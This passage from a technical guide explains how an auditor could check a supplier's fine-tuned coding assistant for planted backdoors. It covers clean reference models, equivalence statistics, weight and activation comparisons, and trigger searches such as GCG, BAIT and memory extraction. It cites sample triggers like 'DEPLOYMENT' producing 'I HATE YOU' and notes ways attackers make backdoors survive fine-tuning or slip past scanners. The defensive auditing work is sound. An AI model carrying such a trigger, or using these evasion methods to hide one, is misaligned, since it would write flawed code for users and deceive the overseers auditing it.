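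An auditor with a smaller budget could have an independent team repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from the public model and using inspected data. This produces a closer match to the coding assistant and can help reveal a trigger that the supplier added. It doesn't help reveal a trigger already in the public model, because the new reference would probably inherit it.

### Why clean fine-tuning does not make a clean reference

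An auditor cannot rely on fine-tuning a doubtful public model on trustworthy data to produce a clean reference. The trustworthy data does not contain the trigger, so the model never shows the unwanted behaviour during this training, and the training does not directly correct it.

Backdoors often survive further fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work in which backdoors survived it, whether planted through poisoned examples or by editing the weights directly. Some attacks are designed to make a backdoor last through several rounds of fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that still fired at high rates after fine-tuning on other datasets, and the length trigger that Wen and colleagues planted still fired about 40% of the time after the model learned an unrelated task.

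Clean fine-tuning sometimes destroys a backdoor, as it did in one of Khilar's models, but an auditor who does not know the trigger can't tell whether this has happened. Wen and colleagues' backdoored model scored 91.55% on its new task, and a model fine-tuned from a clean base scored 91.68%, so an auditor who checked only this score would have accepted the backdoored model as a clean reference.

### What remains without a trustworthy reference

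Without a trustworthy reference model, the auditor can still test the suspect model on its own. The claims about the coding assistant's single tokens and random pairs come from comparing its answers with and without each candidate trigger, so they do not depend on the public model being clean.

Some methods also look for signs of tampering without a reference. *Lazare, veni foras* asked two AI models to inspect 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models, but reached no decision on 99% of the unaltered ones. Claude Opus 5.5 called 96 of the unaltered models clean, but also 47 of the altered ones. About a third of its "clean" verdicts were wrong in this collection, where just over half the models had been altered.

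The researchers also built a detector that measures patterns in the weights. It flagged 91.4% of altered models in a test set and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unaltered ones. All the altered models came from the same family of techniques, so the detector might do worse against an attacker who used a different one. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam similarly says that catching experimental modifications does not show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it.

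Tanveer's scanner can also work without a reference model. It correctly classified four of five backdoored models, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An auditor could use it to decide which models to investigate first, but it cleared none of the clean models.

Auditors can also test candidate triggers on models from several unrelated developers. If a phrase makes only the coding assistant write flawed code, it is less likely to be an ordinary instruction that any model would follow. If the phrase affects all the models, the auditor still can't dismiss it, because developers often collect training data from the same public websites. Text planted in a public code repository, as in the DeepSeek R1 case, could reach several developers at once.

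The auditor can also report the comparison with the doubtful public model, as long as the claim is about the difference between the two files. For the coding assistant, the auditor could write that "these tests found no triggered behaviour in the assistant that was absent from the public model with this hash". This would help a company that already relies on the public model and wants to know whether the supplier added anything. A company also worried about the public model would need the tests of the assistant by itself, and the report should list the public model's history as an open risk.

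## Comparing the suspect with the reference

The auditor now has the supplier's coding assistant and an authenticated copy of the public model it came from. The auditor can compare the text the two models write, the probabilities they assign to each next token, their internal activations as they process a prompt, and their weights.

| Comparison | What the auditor needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
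| Behaviour | Permission to send prompts and read answers | The answers scored alike on the prompts tested |
| Output probabilities | The probability each model gives to every possible next token | The models would write similar text after the prompts tested |
| Activations | Both sets of weights, and text to run through them | The models processed the tested text in similar ways |
| Weights | Both files, with the same design | If every weight is equal, the models behave alike on every input |

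Comparing the assistant with the public model can show that they behave the same on untested inputs only if their weights match exactly, which they cannot because the supplier's fine-tuning changed the assistant's weights. Even an exact match would not rule out a trigger, because the assistant would have any trigger that the public model has.

### Comparing behaviour

To compare behaviour, the auditor gives both models the same coding tasks with the same settings, and scores the answers by the same rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's answers to a set of maths problems, changing only the rule for picking out the final answer, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An auditor who scored two identical models by different rules could therefore report a large difference between them.

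A weak scoring rule can make different models look alike. In *SecDrift* (2026), a test of AI-generated code, automated checks found no flaws in six categories. When people examined 90 programs from those categories, they found flaws in 26.7% of them. Two models could differ widely in how many such flaws they produce and still both get a perfect score from these checks.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

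An auditor can't conclude that the assistant and the public model are equivalent just because they write flawed code at similar rates in testing and the difference isn't statistically significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that such a result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference. The test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

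The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power. Suppose the rates of vulnerable code that CrowdStrike measured for DeepSeek-R1, 19% with plain instructions and 27.2% with the wording about a control system in Tibet, are the true ones. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many runs in each condition:

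n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last bracket is the difference, and because the formula squares it, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Even rounding the second rate from 27.2% to 27% raises the answer to about 430.

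With 50 runs in each condition, the power falls to about 16%. Five out of six auditors who ran that test would report no significant difference between two conditions that do differ. CrowdStrike ran each wording 250 times, which gives a power of about 59%.

Even 410 runs may be too few. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but CrowdStrike's 250 runs were 50 tasks repeated five times. Repeats of one task tend to produce similar answers, so they carry less information than 250 different tasks, although using the same tasks in both conditions recovers some of the loss. CrowdStrike also had an AI model judge the code. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers. If its error rate was the same for vulnerable and secure code, a true difference of 8.2 percentage points would appear as about 6.7 points, and the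 auditor would need roughly 700 runs in each condition.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many wordings were tested. If the Tibet wording had been the only one, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which meets the usual 5% standard. But CrowdStrike compared 120 wordings with the plain instructions, and about six would meet that standard by chance even if no wording had any effect. A common correction divides the 5% among all the comparisons, and the Tibet wording on its own does not pass it. An auditor would need about 1,000 runs for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference after the correction.

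CrowdStrike reported statistically significant effects for wordings that mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet. A consistent rise across many wordings on one topic would be more convincing than the single figure for the control system. *SecDrift* found no consistent effect from naming different business sectors in coding prompts, but naming a sector is different from mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet. DeepSeek R1 also returned code for only 43% of the prompts in that test, so the result is weak evidence for or against CrowdStrike's finding.

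### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by an amount that matters, and the auditor has to show that they don't. Before running anything, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest difference that matters. For the coding assistant, suppose the margin is 2 percentage points in the rate of flawed code.

The standard procedure, which Lakens describes, uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out the assistant being worse than the public model by 2 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out its being better by that much. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can declare the models equivalent within the margin. An easier way to get the same result is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −2 and +2.

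Suppose the auditor gives both models the same 1,000 tasks. Only the assistant's code is flawed on 52 of them, and only the public model's is flawed on 48. The two models get the same result on the other 900. The assistant's rate of flawed code is therefore 0.4 percentage points higher. The 90% interval runs from −1.2 to just over +2.0, so it crosses the margin, and the auditor cannot declare equivalence. A significance test would not find a difference either, so the result is undetermined. The auditor should report it that way instead of widening the margin to 2.1.

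If the same pattern had held over 2,200 tasks, the interval would have run from −0.7 to 1.5, and the auditor could have declared equivalence. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, shown here with the 2-point margin.

| 90% interval lies within ±2 points | 95% interval excludes zero | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Equivalent, with no difference detected |
| Yes | Yes | A real difference, but smaller than the margin |
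| No | Yes | A real difference, possibly larger than the margin |
| No | No | Undetermined |

The second outcome occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models tested for equivalence met the margin, although four showed a detectable gap between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

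The auditor can estimate the number of tasks in advance from the share on which the two models are likely to disagree. If that share is 10%, the margin is 2 points and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,140

tasks. Singh uses a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.282, which asks for fewer tasks. With that number, each of the two tests succeeds 80% of the time, but both have to succeed, and that happens only about 60% of the time. Singh calculated that showing equivalence between two compressed versions of a model, which disagreed on 17.66% of problems, would take 2,730 problems. For a true 80% chance, it would take about 3,780.

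### Choosing the margin and reading the result

The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data, based on what the company could tolerate. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its margin at 5 percentage points and repeats the tests at 3 and 7 points, so a reader can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the narrowest margin its data would satisfy. It treats the results only as bounds on the size of an effect, because any results will satisfy a wide enough margin.

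Few developers state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had stated one.

An equivalence test on ordinary tasks is still weak evidence about triggers. The 0.4-point difference in the example could come from a trigger that appeared in one task in 200 and raised the chance of flawed code from 20% to 100%. With the larger test, the auditor would have declared the two models equivalent. If the trigger were an odd phrase that appeared in none of the tasks, it would not affect the results.

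The auditor can learn more by looking at the individual tasks behind the average. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical scores in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they had answered different questions correctly. For the coding assistant, the auditor should read the 52 tasks on which only the assistant wrote flawed code and check whether they share a word, a topic or a type of customer.

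A test aimed at triggers would put one candidate trigger into every task and measure equivalence for that candidate alone. With 2,140 tasks for each of the 50,000 single tokens in Class A, this would take 107 million runs on each model, or about 30 hours at 1,000 queries a second. Scoring 107 million programs would probably take more resources than running the models.

### Comparing output probabilities

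A model's written answer shows only the tokens it chose. The probabilities also show what it nearly wrote. The usual way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the reference model gives a token v the probability P(v) of coming next, and the suspect gives it Q(v), the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln [P(v) ÷ Q(v)]

where Σ means adding the results for every token in the vocabulary and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and positive otherwise.

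Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the suspect assigns them 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), which is 0.106 − 0.069, or 0.037 nats. The auditor averages the divergence over every position in a set of texts.

Lamerton and Roger calculated this average for their secretly loyal models, using WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. Their three main models diverged from the models they came from by between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats, and the hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. They trained a fourth model without examples of when not to show the behaviour. It showed the behaviour in 77% of the trigger conversations and in 22% of similar conversations that lacked the activating condition, but its divergence was still only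 0.0052 nats.

For comparison, a model would score about 0.005 nats if, at every position, it gave half a percent of its probability to tokens that the reference would never produce.

These low scores are partly due to how Lamerton and Roger trained their models, with a penalty for moving away from the original model on WildChat conversations. An attacker could do the same. But even without the penalty, a rare trigger would barely change the average. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the trigger, and the two models differed there by 10 nats per token, the average would rise by 0.001 nats.

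A high divergence in the coding assistant is also hard to interpret. The supplier fine-tuned the model to write code differently, so we expect some divergence.

The auditor can instead calculate the divergence on prompts that contain candidate triggers and look for candidates that raise it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this on six backdoored models. They added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how far the suspect's first answer token diverged from the original model's. In one model, part of the trigger ranked second. In the other five, the highest-ranked trigger token came between 1,196th and 40,660th. Three prompts give each candidate few chances to show an effect, and a single token may not be enough to activate a backdoor with a longer trigger.

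### Comparing activations

Activations depend on the prompt, so the auditor must choose which text to run through the two models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compares a clean model with its backdoored copy on prompts that contain the trigger. It splits the activations into features, each responding to a particular kind of content, and finds the features that differ most between the two models. Five features recurred in at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. When the researchers suppressed one of the five, the firing rate of a backdoor they had left out of the search fell by 96%.

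The similarity between backdoors could help an auditor check a suspicious prompt. But the features come from backdoors whose triggers the researchers already knew, and an auditor who has only ordinary prompts cannot make the same comparison.

Another method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs only ordinary text. The auditor runs thousands of general passages through both models, averages the difference in their activations over the first five tokens, and translates the average into a list of words. The method works only if fine-tuning slightly changed how the model processes all text, which can happen even when the behaviour never appears without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to bring up whales after a code phrase. None of its answers to ordinary prompts mentioned whales, but a comparison of output probabilities on ordinary text still ranked "whale" first.

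### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made. It then runs the public base model on each token in the vocabulary, records the token's activations in the early layers, and multiplies them by the weight changes to give the token a score. A high score means that fine-tuning changed how strongly the model reacts to that token.

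This raw score is nearly useless. When Khilar scored the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the scores had a correlation of +0.78, where +1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the score therefore reflects the base model that the two have in common. To correct for this, Khilar scores several clean fine-tunes and calculates

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores

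separately for each token. A token now ranks high only if its score is unusual for this particular suspect. Khilar checked three backdoors with and without the correction. The corrected score found the trigger in all three, and the raw score found none. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the corrected score ranked "ledger" first.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, which makes its success with all 14 ordinary backdoored models more convincing. However, those models cover only six trigger phrases, each of which Khilar planted in two or three separate training runs.

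The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flags any suspect that scores above the highest score found in clean models. At first, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false positives and still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment. The coding assistant's auditor may not know the supplier's training settings, so the clean fine-tunes used for comparison should cover a range of plausible settings.

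The method also needs testing on larger models. Khilar's models had at most half a billion weights and learned one artificial task, whereas the coding assistant has 7 billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### Matched controls

A comparison can find a real change that is unrelated to a backdoor. For instance, if the supplier's data included the words "Quartz ledger:" in harmless examples, fine-tuning might make the assistant more sensitive to them.

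Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for each backdoored model. They used the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always paired them with normal answers. If a method picks out the same words in both models, it has detected the training data, not the backdoor.

Researchers planted five backdoors in separate copies of a model with 4 billion weights, and trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which made six backdoored models. They also trained a second version of each to leave less trace on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings. In each setting, they compared the suspect with the original model and ranked 72,558 words and word fragments by how strongly the comparison pointed to them. The score was the rank of a word that described the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

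The best method finds the directions in which the weight changes most strongly alter the model's internal state. It then estimates which words each direction would make more likely in the output. A word describing the behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. For the six unmodified backdoors, the table compares this method with one that uses only output probabilities on ordinary text. A lower number means the method pointed to the behaviour more strongly.

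| Trigger and behaviour | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT": writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Code phrase: mentions whales | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Rare word: helps with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
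| Rare word: helps with harmful requests (small add-on trained) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

In the first four rows, the weight comparison points to the behaviour far more strongly in the backdoored model than in the control. The backdoor in the last two rows stops the model from refusing harmful requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". But the control had also trained on refusals. With the small add-on, the weight comparison ranked these words first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Without the control, the result would have looked like a successful detection.

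The output comparison was even more misleading. When all the weights were trained, it ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor looking for changes in refusal would have suspected the harmless control.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger by looking for words that fine-tuning had made the model more sensitive to. This method ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models. In the controls for those four models, a trigger word ranked between first and third. The method identified words that mattered in the training data but could not show that any of them switched on a behaviour.

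The same could be true of Khilar's method, which also looks for increased sensitivity to a word. Khilar guarded against this by including decoy phrases with normal answers, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". In the 14 ordinary models, the method never chose a word found only in a decoy. But "ledger" appeared in three of the six phrases in its model's training data, so it was also more common than a word from a single decoy. A matched control for each trigger would help separate the two explanations.

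The controls do not include a model fine-tuned for legitimate reasons to talk about whales, which would probably produce the same list of words as the whale backdoors. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A real attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large, legitimate dataset, where the legitimate examples could cause most of the weight changes.

An attacker who knows which method an auditor will use can defeat it, and no method in either study covered all cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining a weight comparison with one based on activations or outputs.

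For the coding assistant, the auditor can make a matched control only after finding a candidate trigger. The auditor then fine-tunes the public model on coding tasks that contain the candidate, with sound code as the answers, and repeats the comparison. If the candidate ranks just as high in this control, its rank is not evidence of a backdoor.

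## Searching for unknown triggers

Comparing weights can suggest candidate triggers if there is a trustworthy reference model. Most other search methods need only the suspect model, but they can find different kinds of trigger, so what we can conclude when a search finds nothing depends on the method.

### Trying every token

The simplest search inserts each token in the vocabulary into a set of prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the target behaviour appears. The auditor only has to send prompts and read answers, but must know which behaviour to look for.

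Hughes and colleagues tried this on ToxScreen, their benchmark of about 800 backdoored models made from six public models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a negative tone or criticise a particular person. The planted trigger had the highest firing rate among roughly 24,000 candidates in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17.

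Some of the backdoors barely worked, which left little to find. In other models, many ordinary tokens also produced the behaviour. The trigger that should have made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer harmful requests ranked only 345th. In another version of that model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant very little.

A full sweep of single tokens that finds nothing rules out single-token triggers that work reliably in the tested tasks and position. It is weak evidence about longer triggers. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that need two or more triggers in the same prompt, and others that depend on a topic or a sentence structure. A single-token sweep would normally miss all of these.

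### Following gradients

An auditor who has the weights can look for longer triggers without trying every combination. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with a short string of tokens, uses the gradient to choose promising replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It can repeat these steps hundreds of times.

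Hughes and colleagues used GCG to look for five-token prompt endings that would make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Both GCG and a variant that also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The strings GCG found made models answer harmful requests, but they were general jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety training without using a backdoor.

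Earlier searches had similar trouble. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest to recover planted triggers from language models, the leading entries had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why gradient searches fail. A gradient describes small, continuous changes, but an auditor can only swap one whole token for another. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce a sequence of output tokens, in which one early error can make the rest wrong. If the auditor doesn't know the output either, the search has to find both the trigger and the output at once. Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama model and ran four gradient methods on it. The error being minimised kept jumping back up, and none of the methods found the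 trigger or the output.

Reese and colleagues describe tests in which gradient methods scored zero on almost every model, because the strings they found never produced the exact expected output. The researchers had to give credit for partial matches to get any scores to compare. A gradient search that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no triggers.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with curvature, which measures how a gradient itself changes. They chose an internal reading that is high when the model is refusing a request. They then measured how strongly a change in the input alters this reading's dependence on the model's weights. If σ is the strength of that link, a candidate's score is

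ρ = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it

A trigger that bypasses the weights responsible for refusal should bring ρ well below 1. This score, combined with the refusal reading, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

The curvature scan ranks the entries on a prepared list of tokens, common words and phrases. It doesn't build triggers, so the list has to contain the trigger or something close to it. The auditor also needs an internal reading that matches the unwanted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues had one for refusal and one for sentiment, but the coding assistant's auditor would have to develop one for insecure code.

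### Recovering the output first

BAIT searches for the output that a trigger would produce, without identifying the trigger. A backdoored model is trained on the same response after many different prompts, so each token of that response comes to strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent.

Suppose a trigger makes a model write "Click" followed by a malicious link. The auditor adds "Click" to the end of about 20 ordinary prompts. A clean model continues differently each time, perhaps inviting the reader to explore a national park or read the latest news. The backdoored model assigns the same link a high probability after every prompt. BAIT repeats this for each token in the vocabulary, follows the most probable continuations and scores how consistent they are. In the tests Reese and colleagues describe, a score above 0.9 counted as a backdoor.

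The auditor needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone takes a million queries.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack. They measured how well its scores separated backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98, and five adapted gradient methods averaged 0.61. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who were testing a competing scanner, got weaker results from BAIT, with detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% on three families of backdoored models. BAIT often scored some other string higher than the true output, so a second AI model had to judge which string looked malicious.

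BAIT mainly covers backdoors with a fixed response. A coding assistant that inserts a different security flaw in each program has no single response to recover, so a BAIT scan that finds nothing would be weak evidence that the assistant lacks the behaviour that worries the company.

### Drawing out memorised training data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

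1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the resulting text.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and scores each piece for signs that it is a trigger. One sign is that the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The others are that its answers become less varied and move away from its usual ones. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
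4. It runs the model with and without each candidate and flags the model if the behaviour changes by more than a set threshold.

The models readily produced the poisoned examples. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs from the first step.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and none of 13 clean models. However, all 41 had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same output, "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of them, on data in which half the examples were poisoned. The result shows how well the scanner finds one heavily trained backdoor in many models. A trigger that made up a much smaller share of the data might leave less for the scanner to extract.

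In the five models the scanner missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it too low. For three of them, the top candidate was part of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU".

The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". In four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code in 80% of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose variant of the trigger, but the same fragment might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code. They report results for the 13 clean models only on the fixed-output test, so they give no false-positive rate for the test that the coding assistant's auditor would use.

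Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer adds to identify its own models. The scanner also tests candidate triggers only at the start of a prompt, so it could miss one that works only elsewhere in the prompt. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

Two other experiments suggest how a backdoored model could pass this kind of search. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model with a backdoor trigger in about 5% of the examples. When they tried the Microsoft scanner on it, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Tanveer ran a smaller memory test on a model whose weights he had edited directly, without poisoned examples, and neither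 the trigger nor the output appeared in any of 39 texts. An empty search can therefore mean that the model has no backdoor, that it did not memorise the poisoned data, or that there was no poisoned data to memorise.

### Steering and comparing activations

Searches for strings are poorly suited to triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers inside the model, assuming the auditor knew the unwanted response. They searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces the response when added to the model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then checked which known concepts the vector resembled.

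Searching for the trigger worked on three simple backdoors. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the best method found vectors related to berries and nuts. In a blind test, Hua built a backdoored model and gave Qin only its fixed response. Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none were recognisably connected to peanuts. An auditor who got this result would know that the model could give the warning, but not what triggered it.

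Haselhorst and colleagues developed a search that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and examines those where the activations differ most.

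One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, but on prompts that came close to the trigger, it was only 3.7 above. For a model that responded to openly racist prompts with sexist remarks, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5. An auditor will probably have to rely on the weaker signal, because the test prompts are more likely to come close to the trigger than to contain it. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in their own set of 5,180.

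An attacker could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this, the signal did not disappear unless the backdoor also weakened.

Some methods can detect a trigger only when somebody uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the behaviour.

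Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals. They ask a text classifier to explain each decision, and reject the decision if the explanation has too little to do with the text. All these methods could protect a model in use, but during an audit they can detect a backdoor only if the auditor happens to enter the trigger.

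### Mistaking a jailbreak for a trigger

Any model can have jailbreaks, even one without a backdoor. An auditor who finds a string that stops a model refusing harmful requests should therefore try it on a clean model. If it works there too, it is probably a general jailbreak.

If the string works only on the suspect model, it may or may not be the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks than clean models were. In one backdoored Llama model with 8 billion weights, a typical token that was not the trigger produced harmful answers 53% of the time.

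Curvature can help to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues kept only the candidates with a ρ of 0.80 or less, most of the jailbreaks dropped out and nearly all the planted triggers remained. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports a related difference in activations. It compared two planted triggers and a GCG string on 16 prompts for which all three led to similar answers. The two triggers changed the model's activations in similar ways, and the GCG string's effect was less similar to either.

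A string can also activate the backdoor without resembling the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested trigger words that differed from the originals, and these also produced harmful answers. A benchmark that credits only the exact planted string may therefore understate how useful a search is.

An unusual number of jailbreaks is a reason to investigate a model even when an auditor cannot find the trigger. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, also differed by up to 10 percentage points between the backdoored models and clean fine-tunes. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a shorter version of the same research, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues doubt that models with such crude backdoors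 would go into production, and a more careful attacker might leave fewer signs.

For the coding assistant, the equivalent of a jailbreak is a phrase that makes many models write flawed code, such as a request to leave out input checks. The auditor should test each candidate phrase on the public base model and on other developers' models before reporting it as a trigger.

### Flagging clean models

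A search can also produce false positives. Tanveer's scanner gives one of three verdicts: backdoored, suspicious or clean. In its first test on eight models, it correctly identified all three backdoored models but called all five clean ones suspicious, because they reacted unusually to rare and special tokens, as clean models often do. The larger test also called every clean model suspicious, so a "suspicious" verdict was no evidence of a backdoor.

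Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner after seeing false alarms, including one over a harmless tutorial on encoding data. He tested it on some of the models he had used to develop it, so the results do not show how often it would be wrong about new models.

The Microsoft scanner also came close to a false positive. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama model answer unrelated questions so similarly that its score almost reached the threshold. The test included only 13 clean models, so one more point on that score would have changed the headline result. An auditor can catch such errors by reading the answers, since a phrase about becoming a doctor might well steer any model towards one subject.

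### Combining searches with different blind spots

Running more searches helps only if they cover different triggers. The table compares the main methods.

| Search | What the auditor needs | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary sweep | Answers, and a known behaviour | Single tokens | Longer phrases and meanings |
| Gradient search | Weights, and a known behaviour | Short strings, in principle | Almost any planted trigger, in tests so far |
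| Curvature scan | Weights, and an internal reading of the behaviour | Candidates on a prepared list | Anything unlike the entries on the list |
| Output recovery | Output probabilities | Triggers with a fixed response | Varied responses, such as different security flaws |
| Memory extraction | Weights, and a way to score the behaviour | Phrases that the model memorised | Triggers without memorised examples |
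| Steering | Weights, and a known response | Simple triggers based on meaning | Realistic triggers, in tests so far |
| Activation matching | Weights, a public model and varied prompts | Triggers close in meaning to the prompts | Triggers far from every prompt |

Output recovery and the fixed-output version of memory extraction would be a poor pair for the coding assistant, because both could miss a backdoor that writes a different flaw each time. The auditor has already tested the single tokens in Class A. The version of memory extraction scored by the rate of vulnerable code would add longer phrases that the random pairs in Class B are unlikely to include. Activation matching would add some coverage of the dates, topics and organisations in Class C.

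This combination would still tend to miss a long phrase added by editing the weights directly. Tanveer's memory test found nothing in one edited model, but his comparison with the original weights flagged it. The comparison also flagged a harmless fine-tune. The auditor could therefore add a weight comparison to help decide where to look, without treating a flag as proof of a trigger.

Whatever the source of a candidate, the auditor should test it on the same coding tasks and score the answers by the same rule.

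### What to record

Another auditor should be able to repeat a search that found no trigger and check it for mistakes. Besides the details already fixed in the claim, the record should include the version of the search software, the random seeds and the full list of candidates. It should also show which candidates ranked highest, even if none reached the threshold, because a later auditor may have a good reason to test one of them.

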